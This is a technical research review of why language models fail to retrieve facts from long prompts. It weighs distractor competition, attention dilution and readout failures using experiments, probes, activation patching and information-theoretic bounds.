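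Irrelevant text can also do harm when it is too short for length to matter. In an example from *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" lowered the output logit of Berlin by 1.1. A slightly longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. The prefix names no other city, and the answer comes from the model's trained parameters, so the prompt contains no statement of the answer for the prefix to draw attention away from. Information associated with a subject such as Germany was effectively unchanged at the subject's own position. Unrelated text therefore varies in how neutral it is, and a small drop in performance after adding it is not necessarily due to length.

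### Rivals and contradictions

The other half of Liu's experiment replaced the neutral filler with statements in the same format as the evidence. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the log-probability of the correct code fell by a median of 4.76 nats, making the code about 117 times less likely than in the short prompt. Numeric filler of the same length lowered the log-probability by 0.004 nats.

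Most of the loss in these figures comes from contradictions in the prompt, so they are not decisive evidence for competition. The keys in the competing statements are chosen at random from 51 nouns, so some statements give the river a different code. The average number of these conflicts rises from 0.8 in a 512-token prompt to 50.5 in a 32,768-token prompt. As with the decoys that Ghaffari and colleagues used, nothing in the prompt indicates which code is right, so even a model that read it perfectly would assign less probability to the right code.

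If a model splits its probability evenly among the designated answer and $n$ conflicting codes, the designated answer has a probability of $1/(n+1)$ and a loss of $\ln(n+1)$. The table compares this loss with those Liu measured on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Conflicting codes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured loss (nats) | 0.03 | 1.37 | 2.24 | 2.48 | 2.71 | 3.26 | 3.45 |
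| Loss from an even split | 0 | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.95 or more |

The ambiguity accounts for about half of the loss in most columns, and the rest is not necessarily a fault either. A model that always follows the latest statement, a reasonable rule for text that contains updates, would have a higher average loss than one that splits its probability evenly, because the designated evidence is at a random depth. At 32,768 tokens, an even split over 50 rivals would give a loss of about 3.9 nats. Guessing among the codes would be right about 2% of the time, so an accuracy of 11% is better than chance.

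The closest match to the KEY1 task in Liu's data is a prompt whose competing statements never mention the river. With these prompts, at lengths of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models lost only 0.02 to 0.34 nats, and accuracy was between 97% and 100%. In another test with up to five statements that shared only the format, the number of these statements explained at most 0.3% of the variance in loss. Liu could not measure their effect in longer prompts because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction.

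The experiments by Zhang and colleagues show competition between distinguishable answers more clearly. When they surrounded a mathematics problem with other problems and their worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of problems at the end of a 64,000-token prompt and 8% in the middle. With neutral prose of the same length, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. Across the first five models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. The 22% may largely reflect coincidences among small whole numbers. In the middle, the models were evidently solving the wrong problem or copying its answer. But when the filler consists of unanswered questions, the prompt may make it unclear which one to answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate an effect of position from this confusion.

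### Attention as a predictor of the loss

Liu's most distinctive result is a drop in the evidence mass, $a^*$, when the prompt contains competing filler. For each model and setting, Liu selected the eight heads that gave the evidence the most attention in the short prompt. He then measured, in every condition, the share of these heads' attention that went from the last token of the question to the evidence. This share was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short prompts, depending on the model, and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing filler.

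Across 126,473 trials with prompts of 512 to 2,048 tokens, $\ln(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss within each model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, the figures were 32% and 2% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 33% and 3% for Llama-3.2-3B. The number of contradictions explained at most another 4% of the variance beyond what $\ln(1/a^*)$ explained.

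If the probability of the right answer were proportional to the evidence mass $a^*$, the loss would rise by 1 nat for each unit of $\ln(1/a^*)$. The measured slopes were steeper, ranging from 1.40 to 3.97. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a slope of 2.22, halving $a^*$ is associated with a probability about 4.7 times lower. That slope is an average, however. The loss on this model stayed near zero until $a^*$ dropped to about 0.35 and then rose steeply, so a moderate drop in attention had no visible effect.

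A routing failure would produce this correlation, but Liu recorded attention and loss in the same run and did not change either one independently. A contradiction would also produce it without any fault in attention. If two statements give different codes for the river and both fit the question, a head that works well has to divide its attention between them, and the model has to divide its probability. In prompts without contradictions, $\ln(1/a^*)$ explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. Losses in those prompts were small, which leaves less to explain, but those are also the prompts where the question has a single right answer.

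The comparison with length is also somewhat unfair, because length varied only fourfold in each analysis, which limits how much variance it could explain. Liu's conclusion that length matters little is better supported by the visible-filler condition than by these percentages. All the attention results come from one synthetic task and models with at most 3 billion parameters.

### How many hard distractors it takes

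*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) avoids the problem of contradictory evidence. Each prompt contains a question, one passage with the answer, and enough distractor passages to reach a fixed length between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Easy distractors repeat a few sentences such as "The grass is green". Hard distractors are Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, excluding any that a language model judged to contain the answer. The researchers varied the proportion of hard distractors and shuffled the passages to avoid position effects.

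The damage was concentrated at the low end. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, at 128,000 tokens with easy distractors making up the remainder:

| Model | No hard distractors | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of the drop in the first 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% |
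| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% |

If every hard distractor did equal harm, the last column would show 10%. The pattern is clear, but "a drop of ink" understates the cause. Each passage has 100 to 150 tokens, so 10% of a 128,000-token prompt is about 100 hard passages. In a 4,000-token prompt, 10% is three or four passages, and Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy did not fall.

Softmax attention should produce a curve of this shape. As hard distractors replace easy ones, the evidence mass falls steeply at first and then levels off, because the hard passages soon supply nearly all of the competing weight. This prediction depends on how far the evidence outscores each kind of distractor, which Gao and colleagues measured on Llama-3.1-8B in the small set of heads that attend most to the relevant passage. The evidence's attention logit exceeded those of easy distractors by about 7 to 10, and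 those of hard distractors by only 2 to 3. The two margins differed by 5.83 on average, so by their calculation a hard token adds about 340 times as much to the softmax denominator as an easy one.

The number 340 is approximate because the researchers averaged the logits over all the tokens in a passage. The softmax exponentiates each token's logit separately, so a few high-scoring tokens can give a passage far more weight than you would expect from its average logit.

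As a rough illustration, suppose there are 1,000 distractor passages, each as long as the evidence, and the evidence leads easy passages by 8.5 and hard ones by 2.5. The evidence mass is then 83% with no hard passages, 11% with 10% hard and 1% with all hard. Llama's accuracy falls much less, from 87.0% to 72.5% and then 62.0%. Either the averaged logits underestimate the attention the evidence receives, or the model can often answer with very little of it. The model may also answer some questions from knowledge it acquired in training. If these estimates are even roughly right, Liu's threshold of 0.35 on Qwen2.5-1.5B can't be a general rule.

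### Lowering the softmax temperature

If diffuse attention causes the errors, sharper attention should reduce them. Gao and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B by lowering the attention temperature from 1 to 0.9 without retraining the model. This widens every gap between attention scores by about 11%. Accuracy fell at every proportion of hard distractors. The researchers suggest that the model's other computations had adapted to the original temperature during training.

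The lack of improvement at a lower temperature is weak evidence against a routing failure. In the illustration above, with 10% hard passages, a temperature of 0.9 would raise the evidence mass only from 11% to 14%. Lowering the temperature also changes attention beyond the lookup from the answering position to the evidence, so it may disrupt heads that worked well. The small model in the earlier experiment by Veličković and colleagues did benefit from a lower temperature, but the researchers lowered it only when attention was diffuse.

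### Removing distractors

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) found that replacing most of the hard passages with unrelated ones restored little of the accuracy that two small models had lost. Each prompt held 20 passages of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. When the other 19 were the closest matches to the question, Phi-2 answered 24.5% of questions exactly right, compared with 52.5% when it saw only the relevant passage. Replacing 15 of the 19 with unrelated passages raised the 24.5% to 30.5%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same change raised the figure from 22.0% to 26.5%, a gain that could be chance. With 80-word passages, Qwen2.5-1.5B did not recover at all by this measure.

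The four close matches left in every prompt could account for the unrecovered part, so it shouldn't be attributed to length. If the first few hard distractors do most of the harm, removing the other 15 should help only a little.

A different experiment by Gao and colleagues is harder to explain by competing content. They shortened prompts of 131,000 tokens in two ways. In one series, which started with 80% hard passages, they removed only hard passages. In the other, which started with 20%, they removed only random Wikipedia passages, so the number of hard passages stayed the same. As the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved by nearly the same amount in both series. The series that lost hard passages did better only at 27,000 tokens, when almost none were left.

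If hard passages accounted for nearly all of the competing attention, removing random ones should have made little difference. The researchers attribute the gain to shorter prompts, but it could also mean that random passages compete more than the repeated sentences for which they calculated the leads. Their accuracy tables support the second explanation, at least for one model. At 128,000 tokens with no hard distractors, Qwen2.5-7B answered 68.0% of Natural Questions correctly when the filler was repeated sentences and 44.5% when it was random Wikipedia passages. None of Liu's three neutral fillers was such varied prose.

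## Probes at the position where the answer is produced

Prompt experiments measure only errors, so they cannot show whether the correct answer, apple, reached the answering position before the model produced banana. A probe at that position gives more direct evidence of this. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied this method to long prompts in *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*. They found a gap between what the model encodes and what it answers, which they called "know but don't tell".

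The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct two tasks. In one, the model had to find the value paired with a given key in a list of 100 pairs of random 128-bit identifiers. In the other, it had to answer a question from 30 documents, one of which contained the answer. For each layer of each model, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the vector at the last token of the prompt to predict the position of the right pair or document in the list, for example 37th of 100. For the pairs, the best layer's classifier was almost always right, even when the model gave a wrong value or replied that the information was missing. For the documents, the best layer's classifier was more accurate than the model's answers, regardless of where the right document was in the list.

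However, the classifier's score measures how well it identifies a position in a list, while the model's score measures how well it produces the value itself, an identifier many tokens long. If the last token's vector encodes the right position, the model has matched the key in the question with the right entry. The value may still be only at its own position, which would be a routing failure, or it may have reached the last token but been outweighed by a competing answer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that locating a document and using it are distinct abilities.

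Classifiers needed more layers to locate a pair in the middle of the list. In prompts with 35 to 50 documents, the model answered less accurately when the relevant document was in a position that classifiers located best only in later layers. This could be because a late match leaves the model fewer layers in which to fetch the content, but a document that is hard to match might also be hard to use.

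### Two binding tasks and two kinds of error

Karim and colleagues probe for the value instead of its place. They use the KEY1 task and a harder one. In the harder task, the prompt assigns alpha, then beta, then gamma to the same key, with filler after each, and the model must give the key's first value. Each prompt comes with about 50 candidate words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

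They sort errors by the model's top-scoring token. If that token is not a candidate word, the model has failed to enter answer mode, which they call a gating error. If it is a wrong candidate, such as "banana", the error is a binding error. In the KEY1 task, binding errors made up 65% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors with 256 filler tokens and 98% with 512.

These proportions depend heavily on the filler, which repeated the rival word to provoke binding errors. When the filler was a single repeated token, 99% of the errors at 512 tokens were gating errors. Some of the proportions also rest on very few errors. On the KEY1 task at 256 tokens, Gemma-2-2B made only about four errors in 800 prompts, all of them binding errors.

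### Apple in the last vector

For each condition, Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of 800 prompts to predict the right word from the vector at the answering position. They tested it on the binding errors in the other half. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-3B, the only model for which they report probe accuracies. The last column shows the score of a probe that could identify which words the prompt had assigned but not which one answered the question.

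| Task and filler | Model's accuracy | Probe, middle layer | Probe, final layer | Guessing among assigned words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEY1, 256 tokens | 20.0% | 8.3% | 73.9% | 50% |
| KEY1, 512 tokens | 0% | 2.9% | 39.0% | 50% |
| First value, 256 tokens | 6.9% | 4.0% | 35.4% | 33% |
| First value, 512 tokens | 0% | 2.0% | 12.4% | 33% |

The token at the answering position is an open bracket in every prompt, and a probe of its embedding scored no better than chance. Any information about apple in the final vector must therefore have come through attention. About three-quarters of the binding errors in the first row were readout failures, meaning that this information reached the answering position but the model still chose another word.

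A probe can find the correct answer even when routing has failed, because a probe can detect a weak signal, and a routing failure means only that attention does not carry enough of the information. If attention delivers a weak signal for the correct answer, "apple", and a strong one for "banana", a probe may find "apple" every time while the model outputs "banana" every time. Probing the final layer makes this worse, because the model's output layer is a linear function of the probed vector, apart from normalisation. At that point only the comparison between the two words can still go wrong, and the cause of the stronger signal for "banana" lies earlier in the model.

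The probe may also have succeeded without any link between apple and KEY1. In the KEY1 template, the question is always about the first key, and the rival is always the word that the filler repeats, so a signal for "the fruit that came first" or "the fruit that appeared only once" would be enough. The 2% chance level is too low a baseline, because a probe could beat it by guessing among the assigned words. The score of 73.9% is clearly above 50%, but the other three scores are close to or below the level for such guessing. They still show that some information about the assigned words reached this position.

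The fall from 73.9% to 39.0% suggests that less usable information about apple reached the final vector as the filler grew. Routing failure and diffuse loss would both produce this, and only probes at other positions could help tell them apart. Part of the fall may come from the probe's training data. At 256 tokens, the model answered about a fifth of the training prompts correctly, and on those the final vector strongly favours apple. At 512 tokens, it answered none of them correctly.

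### Patching attention and MLP outputs

To find the layers responsible, Karim and colleagues paired prompts that had the same keys and values but different filler, which was random tokens in one prompt and the rival repeated in the other. They copied the output of one attention or MLP layer from the random-filler run into the rival-filler run, and measured how much of the right word's lost lead over the rival this restored. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a negative score means the patch reduced the lead further.

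In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the best attention layer (the third from last) scored 0.18 and the last MLP scored −0.20. In Gemma-2-2b-it, the last attention layer scored 0.36 and the last MLP −0.19. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, three late attention layers scored about 0.2, but the last MLP's score was positive (0.07), unlike in the other two models. Karim and colleagues conclude that late attention restores the right binding and late MLPs corrupt it.

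The attention scores fit a routing failure at least as well as a readout failure. If attention output from the successful run helps, attention in the failing run was bringing in too little of the right word or too much of the rival. A test of single heads in Gemma also suggests a routing failure. On the harder task, switching off one head in the last layer raised the right word's lead by 0.51 logits, so that head was probably bringing in the rival.

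The MLP scores don't support the conclusion about MLPs. A negative score for the last MLP means that its output favoured the right word less in the successful run than in the failing run. One explanation is that this layer suppresses whichever word is ahead, which is apple in the successful run and banana in the failing one. Swapping its output from the successful run into the failing run would then suppress apple, the right word, instead of banana, even though the MLP had not caused the original error.

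### Restating the assignment

The largest effect came from changing the prompt. Karim and colleagues inserted the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on the KEY1 task from 0 to 399 out of 400, and its accuracy on the harder task from 0% to 76%.

Restatement helps under every account because it supplies a new source close to the question. It also makes the long prompt more like an easy one, since it puts a copy of apple within about 128 tokens of the question, and Qwen had scored 99.9% on the KEY1 task without help when there were 128 filler tokens. The experiments include two possible controls, an irrelevant statement in the same format and a restatement of the rival, but Karim and colleagues report results for neither. These controls could show whether the content of the restatement mattered,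 but not which fault it had repaired.

The one clear exception was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the harder task with 2,048 filler tokens, where restatement raised accuracy only from 0% to 0.3%. Karim and colleagues attribute this to gating, since the model no longer entered answer mode. But gating can't be the whole explanation, because even with the restatements, the right word was on average 1.35 logits behind the best wrong candidate. The model would therefore often have picked a wrong candidate even if its choice had been limited to the candidates.

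### Available and used information

In their routing efficiency, Karim and colleagues divide the *used information*, $I(V;Y)$, by the *available information*, $I(V;H)$. Again, $V$ is the right word, $H$ the final vector at the answering position and $Y$ the model's highest-scoring candidate. The model computes $Y$ from $H$ alone, and processing a vector cannot add information about a word that the vector lacks. This is the data-processing inequality:

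$$I(V;Y)\le I(V;H)$$

Fano's inequality then turns an error rate into an amount of information. If $V$ is equally likely to be any of $M$ candidates and the model is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, then

$$I(V;Y)\ \ge\ \ln M-h(\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\ln(M-1)$$

where $h(\varepsilon)=-\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon-(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The last term allows for the uncertainty about which of the other words is correct when the answer is wrong.

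In the KEY1 task with 256 filler tokens and 50 candidates, identifying the correct word requires $\ln 50$ = 3.91 nats. Qwen's highest-scoring candidate was right 25.5% of the time, so the error rate $\varepsilon$ is 0.745, which gives $h(\varepsilon)$ = 0.57 and $\varepsilon\ln 49$ = 2.90. Subtracting both from 3.91 leaves 0.44 nats (Karim and colleagues give 0.45). The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe, which was right 73.9% of the time.

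The two figures don't show that the model used about a fifth of the information it had. The probe's score covers only binding errors, while the model's covers all prompts, which is why Karim and colleagues call the 2.32 nats a proxy. More seriously, Fano's inequality gives a lower bound on the information used, and showing that a model used little requires an upper bound. For example, a model that always answered with the word after the correct one on a fixed list would never be right, but its answers would reveal all 3.91 nats.

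In the KEY1 task, the design of the prompt suggests a maximum for how much information the model's answer gives about the correct word. Suppose the model always answers with the rival word, banana, which was chosen at random from the 49 incorrect words. The answer then rules out only one of the 50 words, which provides $\ln(50/49)$ = 0.02 nats. Low use of information is therefore plausible at 512 tokens, where the model's highest-scoring candidate was never right. This follows from how the rival was chosen, not from Fano's inequality.

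Available information has a problem of its own: it ignores how hard the information is to extract. In exact arithmetic, two different prompts will rarely produce exactly the same final vector. The vector could then identify the prompt, and with it the right word, at any distance, even if no later layer could make use of it. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, use a measure that depends on a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{F}$, such as all linear ones:

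$$I_{\mathcal{F}}=L_{\mathcal{F}}(\text{without }H)-L_{\mathcal{F}}(\text{with }H)$$

Here $L_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the lowest average log loss that any probe in the family can reach. Limiting the measurement to one family of probes brings it closer to testing whether the information is in a form that the task needs. However, the data-processing inequality no longer applies, because a later layer can transform information that a linear probe could not find earlier so that the probe can find it.

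### Does the information decay with distance?

The bound on repeated transmission that Karim and colleagues use to explain the effect of distance has the form

$$I(V;H)\le\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{k}\alpha_t\Big)\,I(V;S_0)$$

where $S_0$ is the state at the source, each of the $k$ filler tokens is a step to the next state, and $\alpha_t$ is the largest fraction of the information that step $t$ can pass on.

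Attention can read the position of "apple" directly, so each state in the chain has to include the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens. A decoder-only model does not change those vectors when more text follows, so every $\alpha_t$ can be 1 and the bound allows all the information to survive.

The measurements are also evidence against a fixed loss per token. In the earlier experiment by Liu, Qwen2.5-1.5B retrieved a code almost perfectly across up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler. Even if half of the information had been lost over those 32,000 tokens, the same rate would remove only about half a percent over 256. In the KEY1 task, the proxy for available information fell from 2.32 to 0.87 nats as the filler grew from 256 to 512 tokens. The models and tasks differ, but no single rate of decay comes close to fitting both results.

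Karim and colleagues ran a more natural task about notes on larger models, and distance did not reliably reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 43.5% with no filler and 43.0% with 2,048 tokens of it, while Gemma-2-9b-it rose from 33% to 82%, largely because it stopped abstaining. The theorem may describe some channels, but it doesn't explain why these models fail.

### Making the probe prove more

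Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, designed a binding task that removes several of the shortcuts in the KEY1 experiment. Each prompt pairs eight names with eight actions, adds 64 random tokens and asks about one name chosen at random, so a probe can't succeed by always picking the first action. They compare the probe's accuracy with 12.5%, the score for guessing among the eight actions in the prompt, and choose the layer on different prompts from those used for the final test.

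They also keep the list fixed and change only the name in the question. If the probe's answer changes to the new name's action, it must depend on the link between the name and the action, since the list's words and their order have not changed. In this test, the probe gave the right action 37 points more often than the baseline, averaged over 16 models.

On prompts that the models answered wrongly, the probes beat the baseline by an average of 19.6 points across 14 models, but their accuracy varied widely. Pythia-1.4B's probe scored 64%, while the probe for Qwen2.5-3B, the model in the KEY1 experiment, scored 21.8%. These results don't refute the earlier 73.9%, because the tasks and probe layers differ. They do suggest that the share of errors in which the right answer reaches the position where the model produces its answer, but isn't selected, varies.

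Other controls test for what a probe might learn by itself. In a *control task*, researchers train the probe on random labels assigned to words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that a probe that does equally well on random labels may simply have memorised the words. This control is less useful for KEY1, where the label is the word itself and the doubt is about its link to the key. Changing the question tests that link directly.

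An untrained network is another useful comparison. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that disturbed the activations of one sentence in a list, then probed a later token to identify the sentence. In networks with random parameters, the probe was right 31.5% of the time immediately after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% when nothing had been disturbed. Information can therefore spread to later positions, and become harder to decode with distance, without any training. A probe may also rely on something trivial. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's program would pass its tests.

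A linear probe can miss information that isn't encoded linearly, while a more powerful probe can compute the answer from information that the model never combined. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports inconclusive results from two-layer, nonlinear probes of future text, and notes that such results are sensitive to the probe's capacity and the complexity of its target.

One solution is to require agreement between different methods. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tests models on facts they learned in training, such as a person's birthplace. It combines the logit lens, a version of the logit lens that corrects its bias at intermediate layers, and a trained probe, with a second probe trained on random labels as a control. To pass, the right answer must score higher than other answers of the same type. For a substantial fraction of the questions that models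 answered wrongly, the right answer still passed all three tests.

Ruscio and Thompson also found that the code for an earlier version of their work had normalised the final vector twice. As a result, applying the output layer to that vector reproduced the model's top choice only 16–88% of the time, depending on the model. The corrected code reproduced it 96–100% of the time. Anyone who probes a final layer can run the same comparison.

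### When the probe sees only errors

Testing a probe only on prompts the model gets wrong favors the probe, because the model's accuracy on those prompts is zero by definition. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example with two possible answers, 0 and 1. The model's final vector encodes the right answer exactly. But the logit for answer 0 is always 0, while the logit for answer 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1, so the model always answers 0.

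A probe of the final vector gives the right answer on every input the model gets wrong. One can also recover the right answer from the logits, since the second logit is −1 only when that answer is 1. So no information was lost between the vector and the logits, and the model errs because it ranks the answers badly. A probe that always answered 1 would also be right on every one of these inputs, without using the vector.

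A fairer test trains one decoder on the final vector and another on the candidates' logits, then compares them on the same prompts. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with a fully trained Pythia-1.4B. On the prompts the model got wrong, they found no detectable advantage for the final vector: its decoder was right 14.0% of the time, and the logit decoder 18.1%. Guessing among the six actions in each prompt would give 16.7%, so neither decoder had learned enough for the comparison to be strong evidence against a loss of information between the vector and the logits.

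Comparisons of this kind can also produce false gains. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (Liang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with image classifiers, where "routing" refers to internal signals such as gates. If adding these signals to a probe helps it predict the model's mistakes, the usual conclusion is that they contain information the output lacks. Liang and colleagues kept the real signals but generated artificial "right" and "wrong" labels from the model's confidence alone, so the signals could add no information about them beyond that confidence.

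A small neural-network probe nevertheless showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests. The cause was an ordinary software setting that used accuracy to decide when to stop training the probe, although the comparison used log loss. In a set of 120 tests, using log loss for both reduced the false gains from 50 to none. Even with this change, the comparison missed a weak but real signal in all 20 attempts in each of two cases.

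Linear probes showed no false gains in these tests, but they can produce them. Suppose a quantity $O$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and the label depends on $O^2$. A logistic probe given only $O$ can't represent that relationship. Supplying $O^2$ as a second input lowers the probe's loss by 0.026 nats, although $O^2$ adds no information. For the same reason, a decoder of the final vector could beat a decoder of the logits merely because the same information is easier to decode from the vector.

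### Removing the information to test whether the model uses it

Even a well-controlled probe may detect information that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows this for a probe that separates true from false statements. Disabling internal features chosen partly by their activity level changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as disabling the features most closely aligned with the probe's direction.

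Ravulapalli and colleagues tested for an effect by pushing the vector at the answering position away from the action the model chose and towards the one the probe predicted. Accuracy rose on all eight models, by 16.8 points on average, and a random push of the same size corrected far fewer errors. The later layers therefore respond to this direction. But adding information about the right answer would also correct errors if attention had originally delivered too little of it, so the result doesn't identify a readout failure.

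Lasri and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed what the probe had found. They used BERT, an older Google model that fills gaps in a text using the words on both sides. In "The boy that holds the keys … to the movies", it has to prefer "goes" to "go", which requires knowing that "boy" is singular. Their procedure begins with a linear probe for singular or plural, with weights $\theta$. They then remove the component of each vector $r$ along $\theta$:

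$$r'=\left(I-\frac{\theta\theta^{\top}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\right)r$$

If $\theta$ pointed along the first coordinate, this would set that coordinate to zero and leave the others unchanged. Other directions may still encode number, so the researchers train a new probe on the altered vectors and repeat until no linear probe can predict number. They then run the remaining layers and measure how often BERT still chooses the right verb.

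Accuracy fell where the removal permanently destroyed the number information, which indicates that BERT had been using it. In the controls, directions that encode number in verbs could be removed from nouns with little harm, and vice versa. The damage therefore did not come simply from deleting part of a vector, and a direction that encodes number in one place need not matter in another.

The layers where removal hurt performance also show when the information moves. Removing grammatical number at the noun hurt performance only up to layer 8, while removing it at the gap did so only after layer 9. If it was removed from the gap earlier, later layers could presumably copy it there again.

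Much of the information about the noun's number evidently reached the gap indirectly, through other words. Blocking attention from the gap to the noun across several layers lowered accuracy by about 10 points at most, but blocking attention from every token to the noun lowered it by up to 40 points. If KEY1 works similarly, information about apple may reach the answering position even when attention from that position to apple is weak.

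The same test could strengthen the evidence in the KEY1 task. Researchers would have to start with prompts that the model answers correctly, so that removing the decoded directions could turn a right answer into a wrong one. They would also have to use a layer before the last, because deleting apple at the last layer would simply delete the output. If the removal made the model fail, that would mean the model uses those directions when it succeeds. Researchers could then measure apple's strength along them on the failed prompts. A signal as strong as on the successful prompts would favour readout failure, while a much weaker one would suggest that too little of apple had arrived.

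## Probes at every position and layer

When Karim and colleagues' final-layer probe fails to detect "apple", the result can't show whether attention failed to move the word from its source position or the network lost the word's link to KEY1. A second probe at the source position helps, but information can also travel through positions in between, as a noun's number did in BERT, so the thorough solution is to probe every position in every layer.

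### Building the grid

A 300-token prompt in a 36-layer model gives 10,800 combinations of position and layer to probe. At a fruit's position, the probe should predict which key the fruit belongs to. The word itself, such as apple, would be a bad target there because the embedding lookup supplies it. The prompts should mention KEY1 first in half of the cases and second in the rest, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting which fruit came first. At the bottom layer, the probe should then do no better than chance. At the answering position, the probe should predict the fruit that answers the question. The two targets have different chance levels, so the probes should be compared by how far each one improves on its own chance level.

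A separate probe for each position and layer can adapt to the form the information takes there, but it has only one vector per prompt to learn from. A shared probe uses the same weights at many positions or layers, so it gets more training data and tests whether the information keeps one form. If separate probes succeed where a shared one fails, the information is still present but in a different form. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one token-identity probe per layer and applies it at every position. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, shared a probe across tasks instead. Each prompt gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and an instruction, and the probe had to identify the passage's language from the vector at the query position. It was right 57.5% of the time when the instruction had nothing to do with the language, and 80.8% when the instruction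 asked for it.

A third kind, the *pooled probe*, takes in all positions at once and learns which ones to read. In its simplest form it scores each vector $h_i$ against a trained vector $u$, turns the scores into weights, and passes the weighted average to a classifier:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{u\cdot h_i}}{\sum_j e^{u\cdot h_j}},\qquad \bar h=\sum_i w_i h_i$$

A probe that pools over positions with learned weights is much like an attention head. The learned weights matter because a plain average over 300 positions would shrink a signal held at one of them to 1/300 of its size. In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025), where probes had to locate an answer in a long prompt, plain averages did no better than the last token's vector in the GPT-Neo and Pythia models. A probe can also pool over layers. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes predicted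 how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write, and one that read all the layers had a lower error than any that read a single layer.

Searching a large grid produces false discoveries. Suppose there are two possible answers and 200 test prompts, and no cell holds any information. The best of 10,800 independent probes would still score about 64%. Researchers can avoid this by training the probes on one set of prompts, choosing the best cell on a second and reporting its accuracy on a third. Ravulapalli and Chadha left a plot from an older experiment out of their evidence because its best layer had been chosen using test accuracy.

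Held-out selection protects a claim about one chosen cell, but not a map that marks every cell above a threshold. At the usual 5% level, about 540 of the 10,800 empty cells would pass by chance. One correction is to shuffle the labels, repeat the whole search, and use the best score as the baseline. Mazaheri did this for the choice of layer. The shuffled probes reached 9.0%, above the nominal chance level of 5%, and the real scores were 6.4 to 9.0 times this corrected baseline. A search over positions as well as layers would need its own shuffled baseline.

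### Reading the grid

Each fault should leave a different pattern on the trials that the model gets wrong:

| Source position | Answering position | Pooled probe | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | Strong | Routing failure, or loss on the way through other positions |
| Weak | Weak | Weak | Encoding failure |
| Strong | Strong, but the answer is wrong | Strong | Readout failure |
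| Weak | Weak | Strong | Information spread over many positions, not lost |

The first row covers two faults because information may leave the source and then be lost in an intermediate vector that has to hold too much else. The rest of the grid can help tell these faults apart. If some position after the source holds the link strongly in the middle layers and weakly later on, the loss probably happened there. If no position after the source ever holds it, attention probably never copied it from the source. In the third row, as noted earlier, the probe may have found a signal for apple that is too weak to compete with banana's.

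The fourth pattern could arise if, for example, 16 positions each carried a faint signal for one of two answers, so that a probe of any one position was right 60% of the time. If the noise were independent across positions, a probe that averaged all 16 would be right about 84% of the time. Someone looking only at the separate cells might diagnose an encoding failure. But the pattern doesn't identify the fault, because the model still has to combine the faint signals, and its attention may not do so.

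Every pattern also needs a comparison with trials the model gets right. A weak source on failed trials does little to explain the failure if the source is just as weak when the model succeeds. One good test is to train the probes only on successful trials and apply them to both kinds, to see whether failed trials hold the information in the same form as successful ones.

Low probe accuracy at one layer does not prove that the information has been lost. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that the accuracy of its token-identity probe falls after the early layers, partly recovers, and falls again near the end. By the data-processing inequality, the vectors at all positions taken together cannot gain information about the prompt with depth, so during the first dip the identity must have been somewhere in the network in a form that the probe could not read.

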